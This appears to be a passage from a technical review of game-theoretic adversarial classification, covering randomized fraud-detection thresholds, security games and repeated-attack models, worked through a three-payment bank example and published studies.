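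Roussillon and Loiseau conclude that strategic attackers can make learning easier. The best classifier against attackers who don't adapt could be almost any function of the inputs, whereas a defender facing attackers who adapt needs only thresholds on π_G. Once G is fixed, these thresholds can't label even two inputs in all four possible ways, because any threshold that flags the input with the lower π_G also flags the other one.

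### An example with three payment amounts

The following example applies the formula to invented numbers, and neither paper contains this calculation. A bank handles payments of $100, $200 and $500, which make up 80%, 15% and 5% of legitimate payments. One request in a hundred is an attack. A false alarm costs the bank 2% of the payment. A fraudster gains the full amount if the payment passes and nothing if the bank flags it.

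Since U_u is the amount A and U_d is zero, the formula becomes π_G = 1 − G/A for amounts above G, and zero otherwise. Raising G by a dollar costs the bank an extra cent per request in fraud. It also reduces the cost of false alarms by 1.98 cents per request times the share of legitimate payments larger than G. Below $100 that share is 100%, so raising G is worthwhile. Just above $100 the share falls to 20% and the saving drops to 0.4 cents, so the optimum is G = $100.

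| Payment | Share of legitimate payments | Cost of a false alarm | π | Fraudster's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 80% | $2 | 0 | $100 |
| $200 | 15% | $4 | 0.5 | $100 |
| $500 | 5% | $10 | 0.8 | $100 |

All three amounts give the fraudster the same expected gain, so knowing π doesn't help him. Even if the whole table were published, he could do no better than send $100 every time.

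If the bank implements this π with a uniformly random threshold, it flags both $200 and $500 payments 50% of the time, only $500 payments 30% of the time, and nothing 20% of the time. The next table compares this policy with others, assuming the fraudster responds to each as well as he can.

| Policy | Fraud loss per request | False-alarm cost per request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything (G = 0) | $0 | $2.67 | $2.67 |
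| Randomize with G = $100 | $1.00 | $0.69 | $1.69 |
| Randomize with G = $200 | $2.00 | $0.30 | $2.30 |
| Flag nothing (G = $500) | $5.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Always flag $200 and above | $1.00 | $1.09 | $2.09 |
| Always flag only $500 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

The best fixed threshold, which flags payments of $200 and above, also limits the fraudster to $100. Randomizing saves the bank 40 cents only because it blocks fewer legitimate payments.

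The saving depends on keeping the draw secret. A fraudster who knew each draw would send the largest amount sure to pass, and would gain 0.5 × $100 + 0.3 × $200 + 0.2 × $500 = $210 on average. The bank's total loss would then be $2.79 per request, more than with the fixed threshold. A bank that can't protect its source of randomness, or that redraws so slowly that a fraudster can work out the current draw from a few trial payments, shouldn't randomize like this.

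The best cap is less sensitive to the bank's estimate of how many requests are attacks. It remains G = $100 for any attack rate between about 0.4% and 2%.

The fraudster is indifferent between the amounts, but he has to mix them in proportions that give the bank no reason to change its policy. Roussillon and Loiseau's equilibrium conditions give about 60% for $100, 30% for $200 and 10% for $500. He sends $200 three times as often as $500, the same ratio as among legitimate customers. If he sent $500 more often, the bank would do better to flag every $500 payment.

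### Several types of attacker

A bank rarely knows exactly what its attackers want. One fraudster may want the largest payment he can get, while another wants many small purchases that he can resell. Roussillon and Loiseau give each type of attacker his own gains and losses, and the defender has an estimate of how common each type is. The defender chooses a separate cap Gᵢ for each type i. For every input, it calculates the probability of flagging needed to enforce each type's cap, and uses the highest.

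Flagging an input to deter one attacker type also affects every other type who might send it, so the defender chooses all the caps together. It chooses them to minimize the average gain across types plus the loss from false alarms. With m types, it has m caps to choose, however many inputs there are.

They illustrate this with inputs numbered from 0 to 100. The first type of attacker gains more from high numbers and the second gains more from low ones, while legitimate users cluster around 20. When both types are equally common, the first does better than he would alone, because the defender has less reason to concentrate on him. When the second type makes up only 5% of attackers, the first does nearly the same as he would alone, and the second does better than when the types are equally common. The second type generally does much better than the first, because legitimate users often send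 the inputs he prefers, so the defender loses more by flagging them.

These attackers all choose their best response. The model can also include attackers who follow a fixed script, if the defender adjusts the false-alarm costs to account for them.

### Learning the cap from past data

To calculate the best G directly, the defender would need to know how often legitimate users send each possible input. Roussillon and Loiseau avoid this by using a sample of N past requests, each labelled as legitimate or as an attack of a particular type. For any candidate caps, each legitimate request contributes its false-alarm cost times π_G, and each attack contributes the cap for its type. The defender averages these contributions and picks the caps that minimize the average.

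The method uses past attacks only to count how common each type of attacker is. It ignores what the attackers sent, whereas in ordinary training a classifier learns what past attacks looked like. Roussillon and Loiseau assume that attackers will respond to the new classifier, so attackers' past inputs are a poor guide to their future ones. But the defender has to know what each input would be worth to each type of attacker, which a labelled dataset doesn't include.

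The probability of finding the exact optimum provably approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample size N grows. The proof doesn't determine the exponent, which may be very small in some problems, but even then the average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. In a test with 19 yes-or-no features (more than 500,000 possible inputs), four attacker types and random payoffs, samples of only 100 requests gave near-optimal losses but never the exact optimum.

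Roussillon and Loiseau also applied the method to a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. The average transaction was about €88 and the largest was €25,691. They used only the transaction amounts and assumed, as in the example above, that a successful fraudster gains the full amount and a detected one gains nothing. They replaced each fraud in the data with a simulated attacker who responds optimally to the classifier.

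The bank flagged €700 payments with probability about 0.9 when a false alarm cost 0.6% of the payment, and about 0.1 when it cost 7.4%. Since π = 1 − G/A, these probabilities correspond to caps of roughly €70 and €630. Only legitimate payments above the cap risk a false alarm. By the same arithmetic as in the three-payment example, about 29% of legitimate payments would be above the cap in the first case and about 2% in the second.

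A bank that blocked nine out of ten €700 payments would soon lose the customers who make them. Roussillon and Loiseau say they chose the payoffs to illustrate the form of the equilibrium, and they don't present the result as ready for use. The exercise shows that the method can handle a dataset of this size, training in at most 15 minutes on a laptop. It doesn't measure how much real fraud the classifier would stop, because the fraudsters in the data never responded to it.

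### Why Vorobeychik and Li get a different answer

In both of these models, the defender's probabilities vary smoothly with the stakes. Vorobeychik and Li find a much more abrupt pattern for a defender that chooses how often to use each of two ready-made classifiers. It should almost always either use both equally often or use only the more accurate one.

In the simplest version of the problem, the defender wants to classify accurately while making its classifications hard for the attacker to predict. Suppose it has two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and it puts weight w on the attacker's prediction error and 1 − w on its own classification error. It should use each classifier with equal probability if w·Δ is greater than (1 − w) times the difference between their error rates. Otherwise, it should use only the more accurate one. For classifiers that err on 1% and 3% of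 inputs and disagree on 4%, equal probabilities are best whenever w is above one third.

The defender can always do best by either not mixing or splitting equally, because each extra bit of mixing does the same harm and the same good until the split is equal. If a little mixing is worthwhile, more is too, up to that point. Beyond it, the defender would use the worse classifier most of the time and also become more predictable.

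Vorobeychik and Li then model targeted attacks, in which the attacker crafts one input to get past one of the two classifiers. He always succeeds if the defender uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if it uses the other. He targets whichever one the defender uses more, so the defender should use both equally often, regardless of their accuracy.

The attacker's chance of success is then 1 − Δ/2. If the classifiers disagree on 4% of inputs, he succeeds 98% of the time, so even the best mixture gives the defender little protection. Vorobeychik and Li note that this implies better classifiers do worse after a targeted attack, because they are more alike, but they don't recommend using bad ones. If the attacker can find an input that gets past both classifiers, he succeeds every time, whatever the mixture.

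In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker disrupts a broad share of inputs without choosing them individually. In the basic version of this model, mixing does not reduce the damage, so the defender might as well use the more accurate classifier on the unaffected inputs. But if the attacker targets the classifier that the defender uses most, and the less accurate one is considerably harder to attack, the defender may split equally between them to draw the attacker towards the harder target. Vorobeychik and Li consider this unlikely in practice. They also study attackers who can tell which inputs a classifier gets right, which strengthens the case for mixing, but they still expect the defender to use only the better classifier in most cases.

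Several assumptions separate these results from Roussillon and Loiseau's. Vorobeychik and Li's defender divides its decisions between two existing rules and can't design new ones. Their attacker summarizes a randomized defence by a single classifier and attacks that, so his behaviour changes abruptly at an equal split. Roussillon and Loiseau's attacker knows the exact probability for every input. A successful targeted attack in Vorobeychik and Li's model is worth the same whatever the input, whereas a $500 fraud is worth five times as much as a $100 one.

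The difference in payoffs alone rules out the equal split. Suppose the bank in the three-payment example could use only two rules, one that flags $500 payments and one that flags nothing. If it uses the first with probability p, the fraudster can get $200 for certain or an average of $500 × (1 − p). The bank should raise p to 0.6, where these are equal, and no further, because more flagging would only add false alarms. Its loss is then $2.30 per request, compared with $2.50 if it always uses the first rule.

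Roussillon and Loiseau's model is a better fit for payment fraud, where the stakes differ from one input to the next and the bank can set any probabilities. Vorobeychik and Li's results are more relevant to an organisation that has bought two malware scanners and can't change how either works.

### Separating learning from decisions

A defender that can set its own probabilities still has to find out what attackers want. Li and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, separate this task from deciding what to flag. They first use machine learning on past data to infer the attackers' preferences, then set the probability of acting on each input, accounting for attackers' attempts to evade the result.

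The second step can also include practical limits. For example, a security team may have time to investigate only 50 alerts a day. A conventional classifier doesn't account for this limit, so its operators usually move the threshold afterwards. If the team instead includes the limit in the decision problem, it can spread its 50 investigations across inputs at random, so that attackers can't rely on staying just below a cutoff.

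The calculation is a linear program that is far too large to solve directly. Li and Vorobeychik shrink it by representing the decision function as a combination of a few parity functions, each of which depends only on whether an odd or even number of certain features are present. They also avoid listing every possible evasion in advance by repeatedly solving a smaller problem, calculating the attacker's best response to the solution, and adding that response as a new constraint.

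Roussillon and Loiseau point out that most of these results cover only classifiers built from the chosen set of basic functions. Their own formula doesn't have this restriction, but it can't account for a limit on the number of investigations. In their model, only the penalty for false alarms discourages the defender from flagging more inputs.

### Tests of randomized prediction games

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) adds an opponent to a conventional training method. The defender uses a linear support vector machine and chooses a bell-shaped distribution from which to draw its weights, instead of fixing them. The attacker chooses a similar distribution for how he modifies each malicious example, and incurs a larger penalty the further he moves it from the original. Both choose at the same time, and the algorithm searches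 for a Nash equilibrium.

Training against a simulated attacker moves the decision boundary towards the legitimate examples. To get past it, a real attacker has to make his input resemble a legitimate one, which is usually harder than making it look unlike known attacks. The shift also causes more false alarms. Rota Bulò and colleagues argue that training against a randomizing attacker is less pessimistic than training against a deterministic one, and so should give a better balance between security and false alarms.

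They compared their method with an ordinary support vector machine and two established robust versions. NashSVM solves a similar game without randomization, and InvarSVM guards against changes to a limited number of features. They set each classifier to flag 1% of legitimate examples, then measured the share of attacks it detected as a worst-case attacker who knew the classifier perfectly made larger and larger changes.

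Two of the tests used pairs of handwritten digits, 1 against 3 and 6 against 7, with the second digit of each pair representing the attack. When the attacks were not manipulated, every classifier detected almost all of them. When they were, the new method did about as well as NashSVM on the first pair and about as well as InvarSVM on the second, where NashSVM was weaker. The new method was more consistent across the two pairs than the other classifiers, but not clearly better than the best of them on either pair.

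The other tests used spam from a collection of 75,419 emails, with the presence or absence of 1,000 words as features, and malware in PDF files. Rota Bulò and colleagues report that, across their applications, randomized prediction games improved the balance between detection and false alarms, even against attacks that differed from those assumed in the game. However, they tuned every method on separate validation data to maximize its detection rate against the same kind of attack used in the test, so the settings were chosen with knowledge of attacks that the game did not assume.

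The attack they describe also works against one known set of weights. The results therefore seem to measure mainly how well the training positions the boundary, and to a lesser extent how much an attacker loses by not knowing the draw. In the three-payment example, the bank's saving comes entirely from that uncertainty.

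## Does the attacker gain by observing before moving?

In the three-payment example, a fraudster expects $100 whichever amount he sends, so he gains nothing by observing the bank's mixture. This follows from the structure of the game and can fail when that structure changes slightly.

### Why a known mixture can be harmless

A min-max defender chooses its mixture assuming that the attacker will respond as well as he can. Its worst-case loss is therefore its loss against an attacker who knows the mixture, and an attacker who doesn't know it can't do more damage. In a zero-sum game, the attacker also has a mixture that makes the defender lose at least that much, whatever the defender does. The result is therefore the same whether the two sides move at the same time or the attacker sees the defender's mixture before moving.

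The bank's game is zero-sum except for the cost of false alarms, which doesn't depend on what the fraudster sends, so the same reasoning applies. If he sends $100, $200 and $500 in proportions of about 60:30:10, the bank loses at least $1.69 per request whatever it flags, and it loses exactly that if it uses its min-max mixture.

Roussillon and Loiseau conclude that in their model a defender who moves first would also choose a min-max strategy. They add that the argument still works if the attacker gains only a fraction of what the defender loses.

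The guarantee covers the defender's total loss, not how much of it goes to the attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues note that the defender gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium of their game, but the attacker may not. In the bank example, if about 0.4% of requests are attacks, raising the cap adds as much in fraud losses as it saves in false alarms. Any cap from $100 to $200 then costs the bank the same in total, but the fraudster's expected gain can be anywhere in that range.

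A defender that doesn't play min-max can lose a great deal when attackers learn its strategy. Suppose all past fraudsters sent $500, so the bank flags only $500 payments. It loses about $0.50 per request, all from false alarms, as long as fraudsters keep sending $500. Once they learn this and switch to $200, its loss rises to $2.50 per request.

### Knowing the mixture and knowing the draw

If the bank redraws its threshold only once a day, a fraudster who knows π can also use trial payments to learn about the current draw. The next table shows what he expects from his final payment, ignoring the cost and proceeds of the trials.

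| What the fraudster knows | What he sends | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture only | Any amount | $100 |
| The mixture and the result of a $200 trial | $200 if the trial passed, otherwise $100 | $150 |
| The mixture and the result of a $500 trial | $500 if the trial passed, otherwise $100 | $180 |
| The current threshold | The largest amount that will pass | $210 |

Two trials are enough to reach $210, and one well-chosen trial gets him most of the way there.

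If the bank draws a new threshold for every request, the attacker can't use trials to learn the threshold his next payment will face, because the bank discards each threshold after one use. Many trials would still reveal the mixture of thresholds, but that doesn't harm the bank if he strikes only once.

Randomizing the threshold saves the bank about 40 cents per request compared with always flagging $200 and above, but each fraudster who knows the current threshold gains $110 more than one who doesn't. If one request in a hundred is an attack, randomizing remains cheaper unless more than about 36% of fraudsters know the current threshold.

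### Choosing a threshold on an ROC curve

In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný study a game in which the order of moves does matter. The defender must choose the detection threshold of its classifier. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks the classifier detects against the share of legitimate inputs it flags at each threshold.

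The paper's running example is an attacker who tries to break into a server by guessing passwords. He chooses how many passwords to try per second, and the defender chooses how many login attempts per second should trigger a manual inspection. If the limit is too high, he has a good chance of getting in. If it is too low, staff waste their time on users who have forgotten their passwords. The defender blocks the attacker's IP address when it catches him.

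In the formal version, both sides choose a threshold. The attacker's threshold represents the strongest attack that would pass at that level, so the defender catches him if its threshold is lower. Stronger attacks gain him more if they pass, and he loses a fixed amount if caught. He can also choose not to attack and get nothing. The defender loses from false alarms, from strategic attacks that get through, and from missed attacks by unsophisticated attackers who never adjust.

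The order of moves matters when the penalty hurts the attacker without compensating the defender, as when an IP address is blocked. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, by contrast, the defender gains whatever a caught attacker loses. Suppose the penalty is 2, and the attacker can choose between a weak attack that safely gains 2 and a strong one that gains 10 if it passes. If the defender catches the strong attack two thirds of the time, the attacker expects to gain 10/3 − 4/3 = 2 from it, the same as from the weak one. But if the defender loses whatever the attacker takes and doesn't collect the penalty, it loses 3.33 on average to the strong attack and only 2 to the weak one.

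In this game, the defender gains when the attacker observes its mixture. A defender that moves first can catch the strong attack slightly more than two thirds of the time, and an attacker who observes this will choose the weak one. This doesn't work in simultaneous play, because if the attacker always chose the weak attack, the defender would stop guarding against the strong one. In equilibrium, the attacker must therefore sometimes use the strong attack.

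Lisý and colleagues calculated both equilibria using ROC curves from a real intrusion detection system. In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker struck at the lowest threshold the defender ever used. The defender used the threshold that minimized its ordinary costs 54% of the time, but used lower ones often enough that the attacker chose less than half the intensity he would have used against the best fixed threshold. In the Nash equilibrium, he spread his attacks almost evenly across the thresholds the defender used, which was the main reason the defender did worse than in the Stackelberg equilibrium.

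They then compared randomizing with the best fixed threshold on 34 other ROC curves. Randomizing reduced the defender's expected cost by 5–20% in the Stackelberg equilibrium (15% on average) and by 0.5–14% in the Nash equilibrium (9% on average). In the two cases they show in detail, accounting for strategic attackers when choosing the fixed threshold made little difference, so most of the benefit came from randomizing.

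These savings depend on costs that Lisý and colleagues chose, and the strategies could be hard to use. In their Stackelberg strategy, the defender spends 13.5% of its time at a threshold that flags nearly 80% of legitimate events, and few security teams could investigate that many alerts.

The exact optimum can require infinitely many thresholds, but a modest number provably comes close, and even two can reduce the defender's losses substantially. With two thresholds, the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria often assign them the same probabilities. A higher penalty lets the defender use the lower threshold less often. In the paper's test, once the penalty reached 5, the attacker gave up if the defender used its lowest threshold often enough.

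Strategic attackers also undermine a standard technique for improving classifiers. If an ROC curve dips below the straight line between two thresholds, a defender can choose randomly between those two and detect more attacks than a threshold in between would, at the same false-alarm rate. This assumes that the attacks stay the same, but a strategic attacker facing the mixture will generally aim at one of its two thresholds instead of the one in between, which may hurt the defender more than the technique helps.

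### When the two solutions coincide

Researchers have studied the value of observation most closely in security games, in which a defender with limited resources protects a set of targets and an attacker picks one to attack. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists systems that use such games to randomize checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and assign US air marshals to flights. The models behind these systems assume that the attacker watches first. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) examines what a defender should do if it can't tell whether the attacker has watched.

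In games generally, the answer can depend heavily on this. They give the following example, with the defender's payoff first in each cell.

| | Attacker plays c | Attacker plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defender plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The defender gets 1 more from a than from b, whatever the attacker does. In simultaneous play the defender therefore plays a, the attacker responds with c, and the defender gets 1. If the defender can commit publicly to playing a and b half the time each, the attacker expects 0.5 from either choice. The usual solution, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that he breaks ties in the defender's favour, so he plays d and the defender gets 2.5. The assumption is fairly harmless, since the defender could play b slightly more often to make him strictly prefer d.

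A defender that can commit to a strategy the attacker observes never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because it could always commit to its Nash strategy. The remaining question is whether preparing for an observant attacker is a mistake if the attacker did not observe the strategy.

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the attacker doesn't gain by observing first in a large class of security games. They assume that if a target is attacked, having it covered is better for the defender and worse for the attacker. They replace the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. This changes how much the defender cares about each target, but rescaling how often the attacker attacks each one cancels the effect. The defender therefore has the same equilibrium strategies in both games, and they are the ones that minimize the attacker's best payoff. Any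 of them also forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's equilibrium strategies, so the defender can't pick the wrong one.

The defender's Stackelberg strategy belongs to this set if the defender can always cover fewer targets than a patrol allows. This condition holds at Los Angeles airport, because each checkpoint covers a single target. It doesn't hold for air marshals, who have to fly complete tours.

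Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the defender does worse when the attacker isn't watching. A single patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker only ever wants to attack 1 or 2, and the defender would much rather he attacked 1. If he is watching, the defender covers the first pair exactly half the time, which keeps target 1 attractive enough for him to choose it, and the defender's payoff is 9.5. If he isn't watching, the defender gains nothing by covering targets 3 and 4, so it always covers the first pair. The attacker then attacks target 2, and the defender's payoff is −2.

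Such cases were very rare in the experiments, even in games that did not meet the condition. Disagreement was much more common when the attacker could attack several targets at once, so the result is less reassuring for a bank whose fraudsters split a large purchase into many small ones.

### Attackers who pay to watch

*Security Games with Limited Surveillance* points out that surveillance uses resources, carries risk and delays the attack, so attackers usually act on partial knowledge. In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, An, Brown and colleagues (2013) let the attacker decide when to stop observing.

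The attacker in this model starts with beliefs about how often the defender uses each possible deployment. He can observe one deployment, which lowers his payoff by λ, then update his beliefs and choose again between attacking and observing. If he starts with no opinion about five deployments, he gives each a probability of 1/5. After seeing one of them once, he raises its probability to 1/3 and lowers each of the others to 1/6.

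Let o be the record of what he has seen so far, n(o) the number of observations in it, and U(o) the payoff he expects from attacking his best target given that record. Attacking now is worth

W(o) = U(o) − λ·n(o).

The value of his position is the larger of W(o) and what he expects from watching once more:

V(o) = max{ W(o), Σ P(A|o)·V(o + A) },

where the sum runs over the deployments A he might see next, and P(A|o) is the probability he gives to each. He attacks as soon as W(o) is at least as large as the sum.

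The attacker always stops observing eventually, because each new observation changes his beliefs less than the one before but reduces his payoff by the same amount, λ. An and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of observations that grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With payoffs between −10 and 10, five deployments, no initial opinion and λ = 0.4, he attacks after at most 45 observations.

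They tested three kinds of defender against this attacker in randomly generated games. The defender who planned for the attacker's stopping rule did best, followed by the one who assumed a fixed number of observations and then the one who assumed the attacker knew the defender's mixed strategy perfectly. The order stayed the same even when the first defender somewhat overestimated λ. In a zero-sum example, the defender who planned for the stopping rule covered the most valuable target much more heavily when each observation greatly reduced the attacker's payoff. As that reduction shrank, the defender's strategy approached the one for a fully informed attacker.

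A min-max defender is safe against an attacker who knows its mixture, but it gives up the chance to exploit an attacker's ignorance of that mixture. To exploit it, the defender needs a good idea of what the attacker believed before he started watching. An and colleagues assume the defender has this.

Their attacker watches to learn the mixture, and the defender makes a fresh draw before he strikes. The same reasoning applies to a fraudster who wants to learn the bank's threshold for the day. Suppose each trial costs him c, perhaps because it uses up a stolen card, and earns him nothing. From the table of trial payments, his best plan is:

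- If c is below $60, he tries $200, and then tries $500 if the first trial passes. He expects $210 − 1.5c.
- If c is between $60 and $80, he makes a single $500 trial and expects $180 − c.
- If c is above $80, he strikes at once and expects $100.

A bank that can't redraw its threshold for every request can therefore get the same protection by making trials expensive enough.

### A defender tempted to deviate

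The defender's advantage from moving first depends on sticking to the strategy it has announced. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that this can be difficult. It studies applicants who alter their features to get accepted, such as students who prepare for an admissions test without becoming better students. Applicants know the distribution from which the classifier will be drawn, but not which one will be chosen.

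In one example, half the applicants have feature 1 and are unqualified, and the other half have feature 2 and are qualified. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 by moving from feature 1 to feature 2. If the classifier accepts only feature 2, all the unqualified applicants move there and the classifier is right half the time. No fixed rule does better. But if it accepts everyone with feature 2 and a random half of those with feature 1, moving raises an applicant's chances by only 0.5. That gain equals the loss from moving, so nobody moves and the classifier is right 75% of the time.

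However, once everyone has shown their true features, the owner could reject everyone with feature 1 and be right every time. Applicants who expected this would move to feature 2, and accuracy would drop back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that in their single-feature model, whenever a randomized classifier is more accurate than the best fixed one, its owner can do better still by abandoning it after applicants have responded.

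One proposal is to add noise to the features instead of randomizing the rule. A fixed rule applied to noisy features can also discourage manipulation, and in some cases it is more accurate than any fixed rule applied to exact features. Making an institution work with less information is easier than trusting it to ignore information it already has. Some classifier owners also can't randomize the rule, because the law may require them to treat identical applicants identically.

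The bank faces a weaker version of this temptation. It has no reason to change its mixture while fraudsters keep to their equilibrium proportions, but nothing stops them from all choosing $100. The bank would then pay $0.69 per request in false alarms to deter $500 payments that nobody was sending. Switching the filter off would reduce its total loss from $1.69 to $1.00, but the loss would rise to $5.00 once fraudsters noticed and began sending $500.

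### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker believes

All of these models specify what the attacker knows, or at least how he learns it. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender is also uncertain about what the attacker knows. Naveiro and colleagues apply this approach to a spam filter facing a spammer who may add a word to his message.

The filter needs an estimate of how likely the spammer is to turn an original message x into the received message x′. That likelihood depends on what he gains from getting through, what the change costs him, and how likely he thinks the filter is to flag the result. The defender gives each of these a probability distribution, draws values from them many times, and works out the spammer's best attack for each draw. The estimate is the share of draws in which that attack turns x into x′. The filter then computes a sum over every message that could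 have led to x′, weighting each by this estimate and by how common it is among spam, and compares the total with the evidence that x′ is legitimate.

The spammer's beliefs about detection are the hardest part to model. They depend on what he thinks the defender knows about him, which depends on what he thinks the defender thinks he knows, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress when the defender has no more information to add. In practice, they centre the distribution for the spammer's beliefs on the filter's estimated probability that the message is spam, and use its spread to represent the defender's uncertainty.

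In tests on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, simulated spammers could add at most one word. The method remained more than 90% accurate under attack, while an ordinary naive Bayes filter got much worse. Another comparison used a game-theoretic filter designed around one exact value for the spammer's estimate of the chance of detection. When that value was nearly right, the two performed about equally well, though allowing for too much uncertainty made the new method worse. When the value was far off, the new method was more accurate.

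The method performs well on average against the spammers the defender considers plausible. Unlike the min-max guarantee, it does not limit the damage from a spammer who has learned the finished filter and responds to it.

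## When can a long series of attacks be treated as one?

A fraudster whose payment goes through can send another the next day. Dritsoula and colleagues allow for this by letting c_d, the penalty for detection, stand for the later profit that a detected attacker loses. Economists treat such opportunity costs the same way in models of competition and market entry. One of Dritsoula and colleagues' examples is a publisher of fake news, who earns advertising money from a false story immediately but may lose credibility, or the ability to post, once a platform identifies the story as false.

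A model that includes the later attacks explicitly still needs the one-shot solution, because it is solved one round at a time, with each round's payoffs including what the players can expect from the rounds that remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) does this for an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods. In each period the inspector either inspects or doesn't, and the other player either breaks the rules or complies. If the inspector catches a violation, the game ends, but the violator keeps his earlier gains. If the violator would lose as much by being caught as he would gain by succeeding, an inspector with one inspection left and four periods to go uses it with probability 1/5. If it is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4, then 1/3, and in the last period the inspector is certain to use it.

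The one-shot model still leaves out cooperation sustained by the threat of later punishment, but a bank and a fraudster have little reason to cooperate. The harder problem for them is finding the right value of c_d.

### What the attacker has to lose

Suppose detection ends an attacker's career, and V is the most he can expect to gain over a whole career. He multiplies future gains by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, because he may value them less or may have to stop for some other reason. In Dritsoula and colleagues' model he keeps the reward R(v) even when the defender catches him, so an attack with input v is worth R(v) + δV − δV·π(v). The term δV is the same whatever he sends, so he chooses v to maximize R(v) − δV·π(v), which is the model's one-shot payoff with c_d = δV.

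The argument therefore works, but c_d depends on the defence. A stricter defence makes the attacker's future attacks less valuable, so he loses less if he is detected. In their example with up to 100 accesses, c_d is 120 and the attacker can safely make 23 accesses each time. A career of such attacks is worth 23/(1 − δ). If detection ends it, he loses δ times that, which equals 120 only if δ is about 0.84. With δ = 0.9 he would lose 207. The defender would then need to flag an attack of 100 accesses only 37% of the time to make it no better for him than one of 23, whereas the one-shot solution flags it 64% of the time.

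### Reducing a career to one attack

The bank in the three-payment example needs a slightly different formula, because a fraudster gets nothing from a payment that it flags. Suppose he sends the same input v every time, and each success is worth A. With probability 1 − π he gains A and the chance to continue, and otherwise his career ends with nothing more. So V = (1 − π)(A + δV), which gives

V = A(1 − π)/(1 − δ(1 − π)).

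This is a one-shot game in which success is worth A + δV instead of A.

The numbers below are a new calculation, because none of the papers discussed here applies this formula to the bank. For simplicity, δ = 0.9 is the chance that a fraudster can continue after a success, for example because his stolen card details still work. V is then the total he expects to steal. The next table uses the one-shot optimum, in which the bank never flags $100 payments.

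| Payment | π | Expected gain from one attack | Expected gain from a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | $100 | $1,000 |
| $200 | 0.5 | $100 | $182 |
| $500 | 0.8 | $100 | $122 |

A fraudster who strikes once doesn't care which amount he sends, but one who plans to return strongly prefers $100. The returning fraudster can't do better by switching between amounts, because after each success he faces the same π and the same prospects. The one-shot optimum therefore leaves small repeated fraud unchecked.

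Repeated small frauds can add up to a lot of money. Eurojust, the EU agency for judicial cooperation, coordinated an operation against three networks suspected of charging people's credit cards for fake online subscriptions between 2016 and 2021. According to Help Net Security's *18 arrested in €300 million global credit card fraud scheme*, the suspects kept each charge below €50 to avoid alerting the victims. SecurityWeek reports that they defrauded more than 4.3 million cardholders using 19 million fake subscriptions. Eurojust estimates that they took at least €300 million and attempted to take over €750 million, so perhaps 60% of the attempts by value failed. These failures didn't end the scheme, so the networks were better off in this respect than the fraudster in the formula. The suspects included executives at payment companies, whose help an ordinary fraudster can't count on.

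### Capping a whole career

To limit what a fraudster can expect from his career to B, the bank needs (1 − π)(A + δB) to be at most B for every amount, which means

π ≥ 1 − B/(A + δB).

This is Roussillon and Loiseau's formula for capping the attacker's gain, with A + δB as the value of success. For B = $100, the bank has to flag payments of $100, $200 and $500 with probabilities 0.47, 0.66 and 0.83. For a fraudster who never has to stop (δ = 1), the probabilities would be almost the same, at 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83.

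But $100 payments make up 80% of legitimate traffic, so flagging nearly half of them is expensive, and $100 is no longer the best cap. In the original example, one request in a hundred was an attack. Under the one-shot policy, each fraudster makes ten $100 payments on average, so a thousand requests contain 990 legitimate payments and ten from one fraudster. The next table shows what the fraudster and the legitimate payments cost the bank under three policies.

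| Policy | π for $100, $200 and $500 | Fraud | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot optimum | 0, 0.50, 0.80 | $1,000 | $693 | $1,693 |
| Career capped at $100 | 0.47, 0.66, 0.83 | $100 | $1,551 | $1,651 |
| Best cap, about $528 | 0.08, 0.22, 0.46 | $528 | $486 | $1,014 |

Capping the fraudster's career at $100 is barely better than ignoring repetition. With the best cap, the bank flags about one $100 payment in twelve, and flags the larger amounts much less often than in the one-shot optimum. It can do this because a fraudster who gets caught loses his future payments as well as the current one. The one-shot calculation leaves this out because it treats the share of requests that are attacks as fixed, but catching a fraudster early reduces that share.

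The best cap also depends more on the number of fraudsters than in the one-shot example, where it stayed at $100 for attack rates between about 0.4% and 2%. If there were one fraudster for every 99 legitimate payments instead of every 990, the best cap would drop to about $53, and the bank would flag nearly two thirds of $100 payments. A real bank would look for better features instead of flagging so many payments.

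### Conditions for the reduction

A series of attacks reduces to one round under the following conditions:

- The defence is stationary. π stays the same from one attack to the next, and the defender makes a fresh draw each time.
- Detection either ends the attacker's career or costs him a fixed amount.
- Attackers are independent, so catching one neither warns the others nor makes room for a new one.
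- Probing is free or has a known cost.

If the defence is stationary, the attacker faces an ordinary planning problem instead of an opponent who responds to him. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) applies this idea to a game where the defender first chooses where to place detectors in a network. The attacker then finds his best plan by solving a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under fixed rules. The condition about fresh draws matters because a fraudster who gets $500 past a threshold that stays in force all day can safely send $500 again.

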